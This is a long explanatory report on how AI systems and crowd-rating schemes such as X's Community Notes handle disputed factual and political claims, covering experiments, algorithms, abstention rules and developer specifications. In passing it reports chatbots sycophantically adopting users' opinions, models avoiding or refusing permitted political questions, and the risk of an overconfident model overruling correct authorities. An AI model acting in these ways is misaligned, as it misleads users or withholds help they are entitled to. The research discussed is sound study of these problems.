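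The AI label can also affect people in opposite ways. In an experiment by Mengqi Liao and colleagues, described by Penn State's Bellisario College of Communications, participants assumed AI was objective but distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and the two views offset each other. In another sample, one could easily outweigh the other. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found across three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI was involved. In some cases, knowing this made Republicans see less political bias. Brand names add their own associations. In the survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity, supporters of different parties reacted differently to Grok's verdicts but not to Perplexity's.

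The evidence does not support a general rule that AI verdicts persuade only progressives. Verdicts may affect even people who distrust their source. Glauser describes a study led by Cameron Martel of more than 14,000 Americans, in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced the sharing of misinformation by more than 16 percent among people with little trust in fact-checkers. To settle the partisan question, researchers would need to show members of both parties the same verdicts on the same headlines and randomly vary only the name of the judge.

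### The Luiss experiment

Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, had 76 participants at Luiss University in Rome judge 30 news items true or false, ten in each of three phases. People wrote the false items in the first phase, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other two. In the third phase, participants also saw Grok's estimate of the probability that each item was true.

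Accuracy was 81.8 percent in the first phase, 83.8 in the second and 80.4 in the third, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants rejected about 12 percent of true items in the second phase and 18 percent in the third, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Once the AI estimates appeared, participants also more often accepted false items that suited their political views or rejected true ones that did not.

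The design cannot show that the AI estimates caused either change, because everyone went through the phases in the same order and each phase used different news items. Items about LGBT rights, for example, made up 7 percent of those shown in the second phase and 36 percent in the third. The political pattern remained after Manghi adjusted for topic, but that adjustment does not account for how convincing each item was. Participants also made more mistakes when Grok's estimate was near 50 percent, which may only mean those items were hard for everyone. The experiment does support the simpler conclusion that people's errors tend to favor their own political views. A better version would show everyone the same items and add the estimates for a random half.

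Other work, on AI recommendations rather than verdicts, makes it plausible that mentioning AI increases suspicion of true news. In *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024) found that labeling articles as recommended by AI lowered belief in true articles and had no material effect on belief in fake ones.

### Claims without a known answer

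None of these experiments tested verdicts on unresolved claims. Their measures need a known correct answer for every headline, as in the Grok and Perplexity experiment. When He and colleagues' chatbots called a headline unverifiable, the researchers already knew whether it was true. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that rumors whose truth is still unclear do not fit neatly into their two categories.

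Readers followed wrong verdicts on true headlines about as much as right ones, so they would probably also follow a confident verdict on an open question, though this is untested.

A test would need a different measure of success, such as whether a verdict brings a reader's confidence closer to what the evidence supports. In the 2024 survey on the origin of Covid-19, experts gave a laboratory accident a 21 percent chance on average. Suppose a reader starts at 40 percent, sees an AI verdict of "false" and drops to 2 percent. The reader has moved from 19 points above the experts' average to 19 points below it, but researchers who had labeled the claim false would record the change as an improvement.

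## Systems that require agreement across political camps

Bridging avoids the need for an agreed answer by checking whether people who usually disagree accept the same verdict. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, which infers volunteers' points of view from their ratings of other notes.

### How X decides which notes to show

A rater can mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm models each rating as

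predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint. Viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm's only input is the ratings. It chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, which places raters who like the same notes near one another on a line. On X, this line roughly matches the political left and right. A note's helpfulness is the part of its appeal that is not explained by lenient raters or a shared viewpoint.

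X shows a Community Note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). The note must also pass some further checks. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which was partly written by X's Community Notes team, gives the same helpfulness threshold. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note with a helpfulness score of −0.08 or lower counts as not helpful, and a note between the two thresholds "needs more ratings". X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status after two weeks.

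Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and two raters of average leniency have viewpoints of +0.7 and −0.7.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Viewpoint | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Prediction for the rater at +0.7 | 0.3 + 0.10 + 0.56 = 0.96 | 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.82 |
| Prediction for the rater at −0.7 | 0.3 + 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.16 | 0.3 + 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.68 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

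Note A's predicted rating is very high for one rater but below the lowest possible rating for the other. Note B's is high for both. Ranking the notes by a simple average could wrongly put note A first. If nine in ten raters were at +0.7, note A would average 0.85 and note B 0.81.

The algorithm also pulls a note's helpfulness toward zero when few people have rated it. Laprevotte compares this to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If k real ratings average r after the other terms have been subtracted, then

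i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97).

A note with an average of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This stops a few early supporters from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. In a reconstruction of the algorithm, Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

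Meta uses the same basic method. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, repeats that the company should not be an arbiter of truth and adds that the community decides what gets written and rated. But Meta still chooses the algorithm and its threshold, which determine how much agreement is enough.

### A field test of AI-written notes

Notes written by AI have to pass the same test. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

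The AI notes got better ratings on average, but how much better depended on the rater's politics. The adjusted figures in the last column come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters and between notes, using individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Adjusted AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
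| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as more highly rated across the political spectrum. The raw percentages support this, but after adjustment the advantage almost disappears among right-leaning raters. In a version of the model that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the advantage reaches zero at about +0.55, and the model predicts that raters further to the right prefer the human notes. Because bridging requires agreement across political camps, extra enthusiasm from the left and center can't make up for indifference on the right.

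X also showed 13.1 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 percent of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. AI writers could write a note on a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write one at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average rating of about 0.56 to pass, while one with 51 needs 0.47.

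To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18) but were not significantly more likely to pass the threshold. These raters had seen the competing notes in an unknown order, so what they learned from one note may have affected how they rated the next.

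Another check compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6 percent of the AI notes and 22.8 percent of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So when the AI writer had an equal opportunity to collect ratings, it seems to have been about as good as people at producing notes that both camps accept.

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6 against 25.7 percent of critical ratings), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The study measured raters' opinions of the notes and the reliability of the cited sites, but not whether the notes were true. It also tested only one AI writer, and others on X may perform differently.

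### Neutrality as balanced approval

Researchers have applied a similar idea to chatbots' answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, from May 2026, defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal.

The researchers measure how much each side approves of each available answer. They discard an answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Discarding answers this way normally rules out one that both sides dislike equally, even though it is balanced.

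The study covered 20 American policy issues, such as abortion and gun control, with ten questions on each taken from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others were angry or loaded. Five models gave their default answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each rated four answers on seven statements, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table gives average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means "agree".

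| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer met the study's definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. Approval of Grok's default answers was almost as even between the two sides on average, but on 19 issues another answer raised approval on at least one side without lowering it on the other. People's approval fell surprisingly little when they got a balanced answer instead of one from their own side, by about 0.06 on average in each camp. The drop was much larger on some issues, including abortion for conservatives. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school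 vouchers, writing, "There are not two sides of this coin".

These results apply to disputes about values, because the researchers deliberately left out purely factual questions. They also used only American participants and assumed that each issue had two main sides. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they have not tested this.

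Requiring agreement across political camps is questionable when one camp rejects clear evidence. The paper suggests including a position when enough people hold it. By that standard, an answer about whether the 2020 election was stolen would need a paragraph arguing that it was, which would be false balance. Seeking equal approval from both camps makes more sense for disputes about values, such as single-payer health care. On the minimum wage, researchers could ask whether both sides accept a summary of the evidence as fair, but they would still need economists to check its accuracy.

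### Agreement and truth

Community Notes has the same weakness, because its algorithm uses ratings and never examines the evidence. Both camps can accept a mistake, particularly on a subject that few raters know well. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters may also reject a correct note because it leaves out context, answers the wrong claim or lacks the sources they expect.

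The notes that X shows seem to be fairly accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. But there is plenty of good evidence about vaccines, so the result is weak evidence that notes are accurate on questions researchers have not settled.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from simulations. They assigned each simulated note a true helpfulness, generated ratings and ran X's published code. With realistic numbers of ratings, the algorithm left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of the notes it published were unhelpful. In a smaller, unpolarized simulation where everybody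 rated every note, it missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones, which suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the problem. These error rates depend on assumptions about how people rate, and "helpful" in the simulation does not mean "true", so they do not estimate how often real notes are wrong.

More often, no note appears on a contested claim. This can be an advantage. If a note says that a minimum-wage increase destroyed jobs, and raters on the left reject it, X does not show it, whereas a classifier limited to "true" and "false" would have to choose one. But a note correcting the claim that the 2020 election was stolen can also go unshown if enough raters on the right reject it. X gives both notes the status "needs more ratings", although the evidence is settled only on the election claim.

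### The posts that get no note

Success rates vary widely by subject. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each. They assigned topics by keyword, which worked for about a fifth of the notes.

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.9% |
| Covid-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
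| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Nearly everybody dislikes scammers, so both camps can easily accept a note about a fake giveaway. Singh and colleagues found an even lower rate for US politics. Of the notes in their dataset, which covered 78,698 political posts, 3.6 percent were rated helpful, 4.2 percent unhelpful, and the remaining 92 percent or so never got a decision. Their sample included notes with very few ratings, which partly explains the lower figure.

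Some notes go unpublished because raters disagree about something other than left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos had the model place raters on two dimensions instead of one, it predicted unseen ratings more accurately. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

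For example, a Republican and a Democrat who both distrust health agencies may reject the same vaccine note, while a Republican and a Democrat who trust them both accept it. X's single line can't represent that disagreement properly. If X added a second line, it would still have to decide whether a note needs agreement on both lines or on either one. Requiring both would leave even more posts without notes, while accepting either would publish notes that many people reject. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

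Missing notes may also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and co-authors, which found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. If X labels scams reliably but seldom labels false claims about immigration, some readers may conclude that the immigration claims have been checked and found true.

AI can write more notes, but that won't help much if most of them still wait for ratings. According to Laprevotte, Meta publishes about 6 percent of proposed notes, an even smaller share than X does.

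### Notes that arrive late or disappear

A note on X can reduce resharing among the people who see it but do little to limit a post's overall spread, because notes appear late. Laprevotte and Truong et al. both cite an average delay of about 26 hours between a post and its note. Notes have historically become visible after roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened. Laprevotte also cites studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. If that reduction applies only to the last fifth of a post's reshares, total reshares fall by about 9 to 12 percent.

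*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2 percent later lost their helpful status and were no longer shown. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear. Notes attracted many more ratings once they became visible. People with views similar to the note author's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative.

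This could be partisan backlash against accurate notes, or some of the early agreement may have come from a small, unrepresentative group of raters whose mistake later ratings corrected. Chuai and colleagues did not establish how many of the lost notes were accurate. X has since added a waiting period, during which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings before readers see it. That should make displayed notes more stable, but it also delays them further.

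To publish notes sooner, Laprevotte proposes that X stop requiring a fixed score and show a note if its support and opposition from each camp are at least as favorable as those of five notes already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not. For notes that both systems published, it was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Randomly chosen raters gave the extra notes favorable ratings 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for X's usual notes. Saving an hour makes little difference when the delay is a day, but the rule could noticeably improve coverage.

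### Coordinated raters

People who want to stop a note can organize against it. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, posted a claim on X about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A note refuting the claim gained "helpful" status after about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked, because many notes lose their status without one. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

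In Truong and colleagues' simulations, a minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could block the helpful notes they targeted. Blocking is easier than it would be under a simple majority vote because a note can fail if it loses the support of either camp.

Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated raters could also get a bad note approved by making their support look like agreement between opposing camps. They studied only the core algorithm and report that X has deployed defenses against this kind of manipulation. X also looks for groups of raters who act together. Outsiders can study these problems because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta had released neither when Truong and colleagues wrote in November 2025, so outsiders could not run the same tests on Meta's system.

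Defending against one kind of manipulation can make another easier. In Laprevotte's tests, the proposed faster rule made it much harder for hostile raters to block a note but easier for a small group to get one published.

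## Models that abstain, refer the case or report the disagreement

When raters from opposing camps disagree about a note, X doesn't show it. A classifier can withhold its verdict too, but its developers have to decide in advance how unsure it must be before it does so. It can abstain (give no verdict) or defer (pass the decision to another judge or adopt that judge's view). A chatbot can also describe the disagreement.

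### When to refer a claim

*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and software share decisions, credits C. K. Chow with introducing classifiers that can decline a case. Chow's rule adds a third action to the choice between removing a post and leaving it up. Let d be the cost of referring a claim to a reviewer, including the reviewer's time and any harm the post does while it waits. As before, p is the probability that the claim is false, removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referral costs d whatever p is, so it is the cheapest action when

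d/C_FN < p < 1 − d/C_FP.

Suppose a platform assigns a penalty of 9 to a wrong removal, 1 to a missed falsehood and 0.5 to a referral. To minimize the expected penalty, it should refer a post when the probability that the post is false is between 0.5 and about 0.94. It should leave the post up below that range and remove it above.

| Probability that the claim is false | Cost of removing | Cost of leaving | Cost of referring | Cheapest action |
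|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Leave |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Remove |

With only two actions, the same costs give a single threshold of 0.9, and the claim in the middle row stays up. The referral range shrinks as d rises and disappears when d reaches 0.9. Waiting is part of the cost of referral, so a platform whose reviewers have a long backlog should refer fewer claims.

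The example also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer's likely mistakes add 0.3 to the cost, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 0.91. Referral makes most sense when a reviewer can learn something the model can't, for example by phoning a county election office about a new rumor. A reviewer investigating the origin of Covid-19 will lack the same Chinese records as the model, so further review mostly adds delay. Telling readers what nobody knows yet would be more useful.

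### Whether models recognize their own uncertainty

Chow's rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a model rates each claim in a group 97 percent likely to be false, but only 80 percent of them are. The platform will remove them at an expected loss of 1.8 per claim, compared with 0.5 for referral. If a model is overconfident, almost none of its probabilities may fall in the range that triggers referral.

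Researchers often measure this problem with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculate

Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the error for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was 23.5 percentage points on a set of scientific claims. A score that combined the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points. That is a clear improvement, but still a large error for a rule that treats 0.90 and 0.95 differently.

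There is less evidence on political claims. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organizations had already assessed. Smaller models were less accurate than larger ones but more confident. A newsroom that can afford only a small model would therefore get few referrals when it needs many. Because the correct answers came from fact-checkers, these results don't cover claims that remain unresolved.

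Letting a model decline to judge a claim can still help. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gave GPT-4 that option on PolitiFact claims, and the model did better on the claims it did answer. The researchers had classed most of the claims it declined as hard or impossible to judge.

The option to abstain did not reduce errors in a test of a newer model. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, compared two systems built on GPT-5.4, using 95 claims. One searched the web and always answered. The other could also search scholarly papers, run code and answer "uncertain". Each made two mistakes, and the second also declined six claims. Yang describes abstention as a safety measure and notes that the system relied on web pages, news or forums for five of the six claims it declined, but it also relied on such sources for most of the claims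 it answered.

The system that could abstain also had a worse Brier score (0.0385 against 0.0213, where lower is better). The comparison is a little unfair because the scoring treats each "uncertain" as a 50 percent forecast, and those six forecasts alone add about 0.016 to the average, nearly the size of the gap. More importantly, every claim in the test was labeled true or false, so "uncertain" could never be correct. DeVerna and colleagues had the same problem with PolitiFact's archive, so their main scores gave no credit for "Not Enough Information".

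*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which studies AI systems that rule on benefits claims, uses a better design. Some of its cases are clearly eligible, some are clearly ineligible, and in the rest a competent official would wait for more facts. A political version would need claims that reviewers from both parties agreed were unsettled.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how models handle weak political evidence. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and supplied passages to answer from. In some versions they removed the relevant passage, made it vague, or added one that contradicted it. They scored each answer for accuracy, neutral tone and suitable confidence.

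In the German test, the models scored an average of 97 percent with clear evidence, 86 percent with none, 85 percent with vague evidence and 80 percent with contradictory evidence. GPT-5.4 always abstained when the passage was missing. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that it was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen. A strict rule of abstention would therefore have withheld many correct answers, but readers had no way to tell which answers were wrong.

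GPT-5.4 did much worse with contradictory evidence, which is more relevant to contested claims. In the German test, it and Qwen often adopted the position of whichever passage came first. Claude mentioned both positions but didn't fully describe either. A model can therefore be excellent at detecting a lack of evidence and still fail to detect conflicting evidence. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the language or the parties.

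Abstention was also uneven across parties. When the evidence was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other German parties, which the researchers attribute to the model readily answering from memory about that party. A panel of three smaller models assigned all these scores, and no human checked them. The test also covered only what parties think, not whether their claims are true.

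### Choosing who decides

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a method for training a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. The rejector learns from past examples of the expert's decisions. Chow's rule refers a case when the model is unsure, whereas this method compares the model's accuracy with the expert's. For example, if the model judges 70 percent of health claims correctly and the expert 90 percent, the expert should get those claims. If the model judges 85 percent of budget claims correctly and the expert 75 percent, the model should keep them, even when it is somewhat unsure.

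That comparison requires correct answers to past cases. If developers use the expert's verdicts as labels, the expert will be right by definition, and deferring will always look wise. If they use somebody else's verdicts, the system learns which expert agrees with that person. Developers therefore can't choose an expert for contested claims on measured accuracy alone.

"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five things a layperson can consider when choosing between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their ratings by qualified authorities, their interests and biases, and their track records. None of these easily settles a dispute about the minimum wage. The arguments depend on statistical methods that few laypeople can judge. The number of economists on each side is informative only if they reached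 their views somewhat independently. Both sides include distinguished professors, and each can accuse the other of political bias. Track records would help most, but determining which economists were right about earlier increases would require settling much of the original question.

Adam Elga argues in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each has grounds to think the other is a poor judge of the subject. Two camps trying to choose an expert face the same problem. Someone who thinks public health agencies misjudged lockdowns will probably not accept them as judges of disputes about vaccines, while someone who thinks the agencies did well will see no reason to replace them.

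Official bodies have the advantage that their positions are public and somebody is responsible for them. But those positions can change when the research has not, as the CDC's did on vaccines and autism.

A balanced panel protects better against capture by one side, but it may not reach a decision. In one misinformation task described in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they judged. It is also unclear what the panel should balance. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can improve judgments on complex factual questions as well as on matters of taste, but only if it is relevant to the task. They also warn that belonging to a group does not by itself give a person the group's distinctive knowledge. Three Democrats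 and three Republicans who have never read a study of the minimum wage would balance the parties without representing the dispute among economists. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people exchange their reasons as well as their conclusions, which would at least let readers see why a panel had split.

The remaining choice is to return the question to the user, with the evidence on each side. This respects the user's judgment, but it takes time and assumes that the summary is fair. It is also different from adopting the user's opinion, a common failing of chatbots. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model should be able to maintain a different view under pressure, and that when it does change its answer, the user should be able to tell whether new reasons or sycophancy caused the change. Grok met the first requirement when it refused to agree that the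 2020 election was stolen.

### Juries of simulated people

Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit. An ordinary classifier learns from labels that usually reflect a majority vote, so minority views disappear before training starts. Gordon and colleagues instead built a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new post. The operator specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The software selects annotators who fit that description, predicts their votes and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and returns the median result.

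The researchers tested the method on 107,620 toxic comments, each with five ratings. They asked content moderators to design juries and analyzed 16 of the designs. On average, these juries changed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. The changes tended to fall on more divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose verdict changed, and 37.2 percent of the time about the others.

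The method suits judgments about toxicity because the people a comment targets may understand better than others why it is hurtful. It is less suited to factual claims. A jury of six conservatives and six liberals could predict how such people would label "the last minimum-wage increase eliminated 50,000 jobs", but it would not check the claim against employment records. The jurors are simulations based on old labels, so they can't take into account a study published yesterday. They also never discuss the case with one another.

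The software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which could still be useful for factual claims. If replacing one liberal with one conservative turns "false" into "true", the platform has good reason not to present either verdict as settled. A verdict that is hard to reverse can still be wrong. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company might use juries to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend that it publish the jury's composition, and insist that it remains responsible for the result.

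### Three ways to represent disagreement

A chatbot that can represent several views may not need to choose a judge. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. An *Overton pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A *steerable* model answers from a specified perspective. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 60 percent of that group says yes, about 60 percent of the model's replies will be yes.

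On a question of values, such as whether to adopt single-payer health care, a user might reasonably want to hear the main positions, read the best libertarian case, or learn how opinion divides. These kinds of answer work less well for an unresolved factual question, such as whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident.

An Overton pluralistic answer would usefully describe both animal spillover and a laboratory accident. But Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if either there is suggestive evidence for it or "significant swaths of the population would agree". By the second test, the theory that scientists engineered the virus could also qualify, because many people believe it. Listing all three theories might then make them look equally good. The researchers acknowledge this risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but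 add that language models at the time struggled to do so.

Steering would produce an even more misleading answer if the user didn't notice it. A model steered toward the White House's perspective would call a laboratory leak the true origin of the virus. A model steered toward the perspective of the "Proximal origin" paper would say that the evidence favors an animal origin. Both answers could accurately describe what somebody believes, and a student preparing for a debate might want them, but neither would tell an ordinary user how strong the evidence is.

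The distributional method is the least suitable of the three. If 60 percent of the public believed a laboratory accident had happened, the model would tell six users in ten that it had and the other four that it hadn't. Its replies would match public opinion, but every user would get a definite answer to an open question. Using virologists as the population instead might improve the proportions, but it wouldn't fix this problem. A person who asks a factual question usually wants to know what the evidence supports, so a single reply has to include the uncertainty.

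Researchers are reducing the computing these methods need. Earlier systems produced a range of views by combining a main model with several community-specific ones, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to do it alone. For factual claims, it is harder to decide which views have enough evidence to be included.

### The cost of refusing

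Refusal is the simplest form of abstention, but it may not be neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality cannot be achieved, partly because even silence can favor the stronger side. They propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What happens | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
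| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | The information may confuse or subtly endorse a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Weak views may look credible |
| Output transparency | The model answers and labels its bias | The biased answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets similar treatment | Answers can't adapt to the person |
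| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's politics | It may reinforce the user's bias |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's overall bias | The bias remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Users may face conflicting answers or misinformation |

Refusal can do harm, for example if members of a minority group ask about their legal rights and get no answer. It can also be one-sided, as Bakke and Heggelund found with Llama. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one party's doubtful claims but checks the other's, each refusal may look neutral even though the overall pattern is skewed. Even an honest "unsure" can influence readers, as it did in the headline experiments, and the effect seems to depend on the wording.

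Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. They wanted the models to answer questions about voting and human rights directly, refuse harmful requests, and give several viewpoints on political opinions. GPT-4o came closest, answering 88.6 percent of voting questions directly and giving several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious than the researchers wanted. It avoided 16.7 percent of the rights questions and gave several viewpoints on another 68.8 percent. DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent of opinion questions.

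These figures depend on which response the researchers considered right for each kind of question, a choice they describe as subjective. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators on only 75 percent of a small sample. The models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

The test also had no category for factual claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The closest was a set of 17 American political conspiracy theories, for which the researchers wanted the model to discuss the arguments if the user seemed curious and refuse if the question was manipulative. Their proposed decision tree for choosing a technique also has trouble with factual questions. They give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a difficult case because people may interpret the tree's questions differently. The scientific evidence on that question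 is clear, so presenting both sides as equals would be false balance.

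## What developers and governments ask of models on disputed facts

Companies that build chatbots have to choose among these techniques. Some publish their choices in a behavior specification, which describes how their models should act. Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models to follow these documents. The US government has set conditions for the language models it buys. These companies and the government all want models to be accurate and politically fair, but they leave open much of how models should handle claims whose evidence is disputed.

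### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets different standards for questions with clear evidence, open questions and disputes about values. Claude should remain accurate and complete on politically sensitive subjects. Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of its honesty norms. Where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", Claude should try to represent several perspectives. It should generally keep its political opinions to itself unless a user asks, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and it should make the best case for most viewpoints on request.

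The web version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, had the same political passage at the end of May 2026. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. A model that did this well would have kept its verdict on vaccines and autism when the CDC rewrote its page.

The instruction helps only if the model judges the evidence better than the institution does. Models are often overconfident, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on scientific claims, and an overconfident model could use the same permission to overrule a health agency that is right.

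The constitution also contains two tests of whether a question is open. The political passage relies on consensus, as Diana Hess's test does, while the passage on confidence relies on evidence, as Michael Hand's does. The two tests can conflict, as they may over the 2020 election, and the political passage doesn't specify whose consensus counts. The most sensible reading is that it means consensus among people who have examined the evidence, but the model has to infer that.

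The phrase "empirical or moral" also means that two kinds of dispute get the same remedy. Describing several perspectives is a good way to answer a question about abortion, but an answer about the origin of Covid-19 should also include how likely each explanation is.

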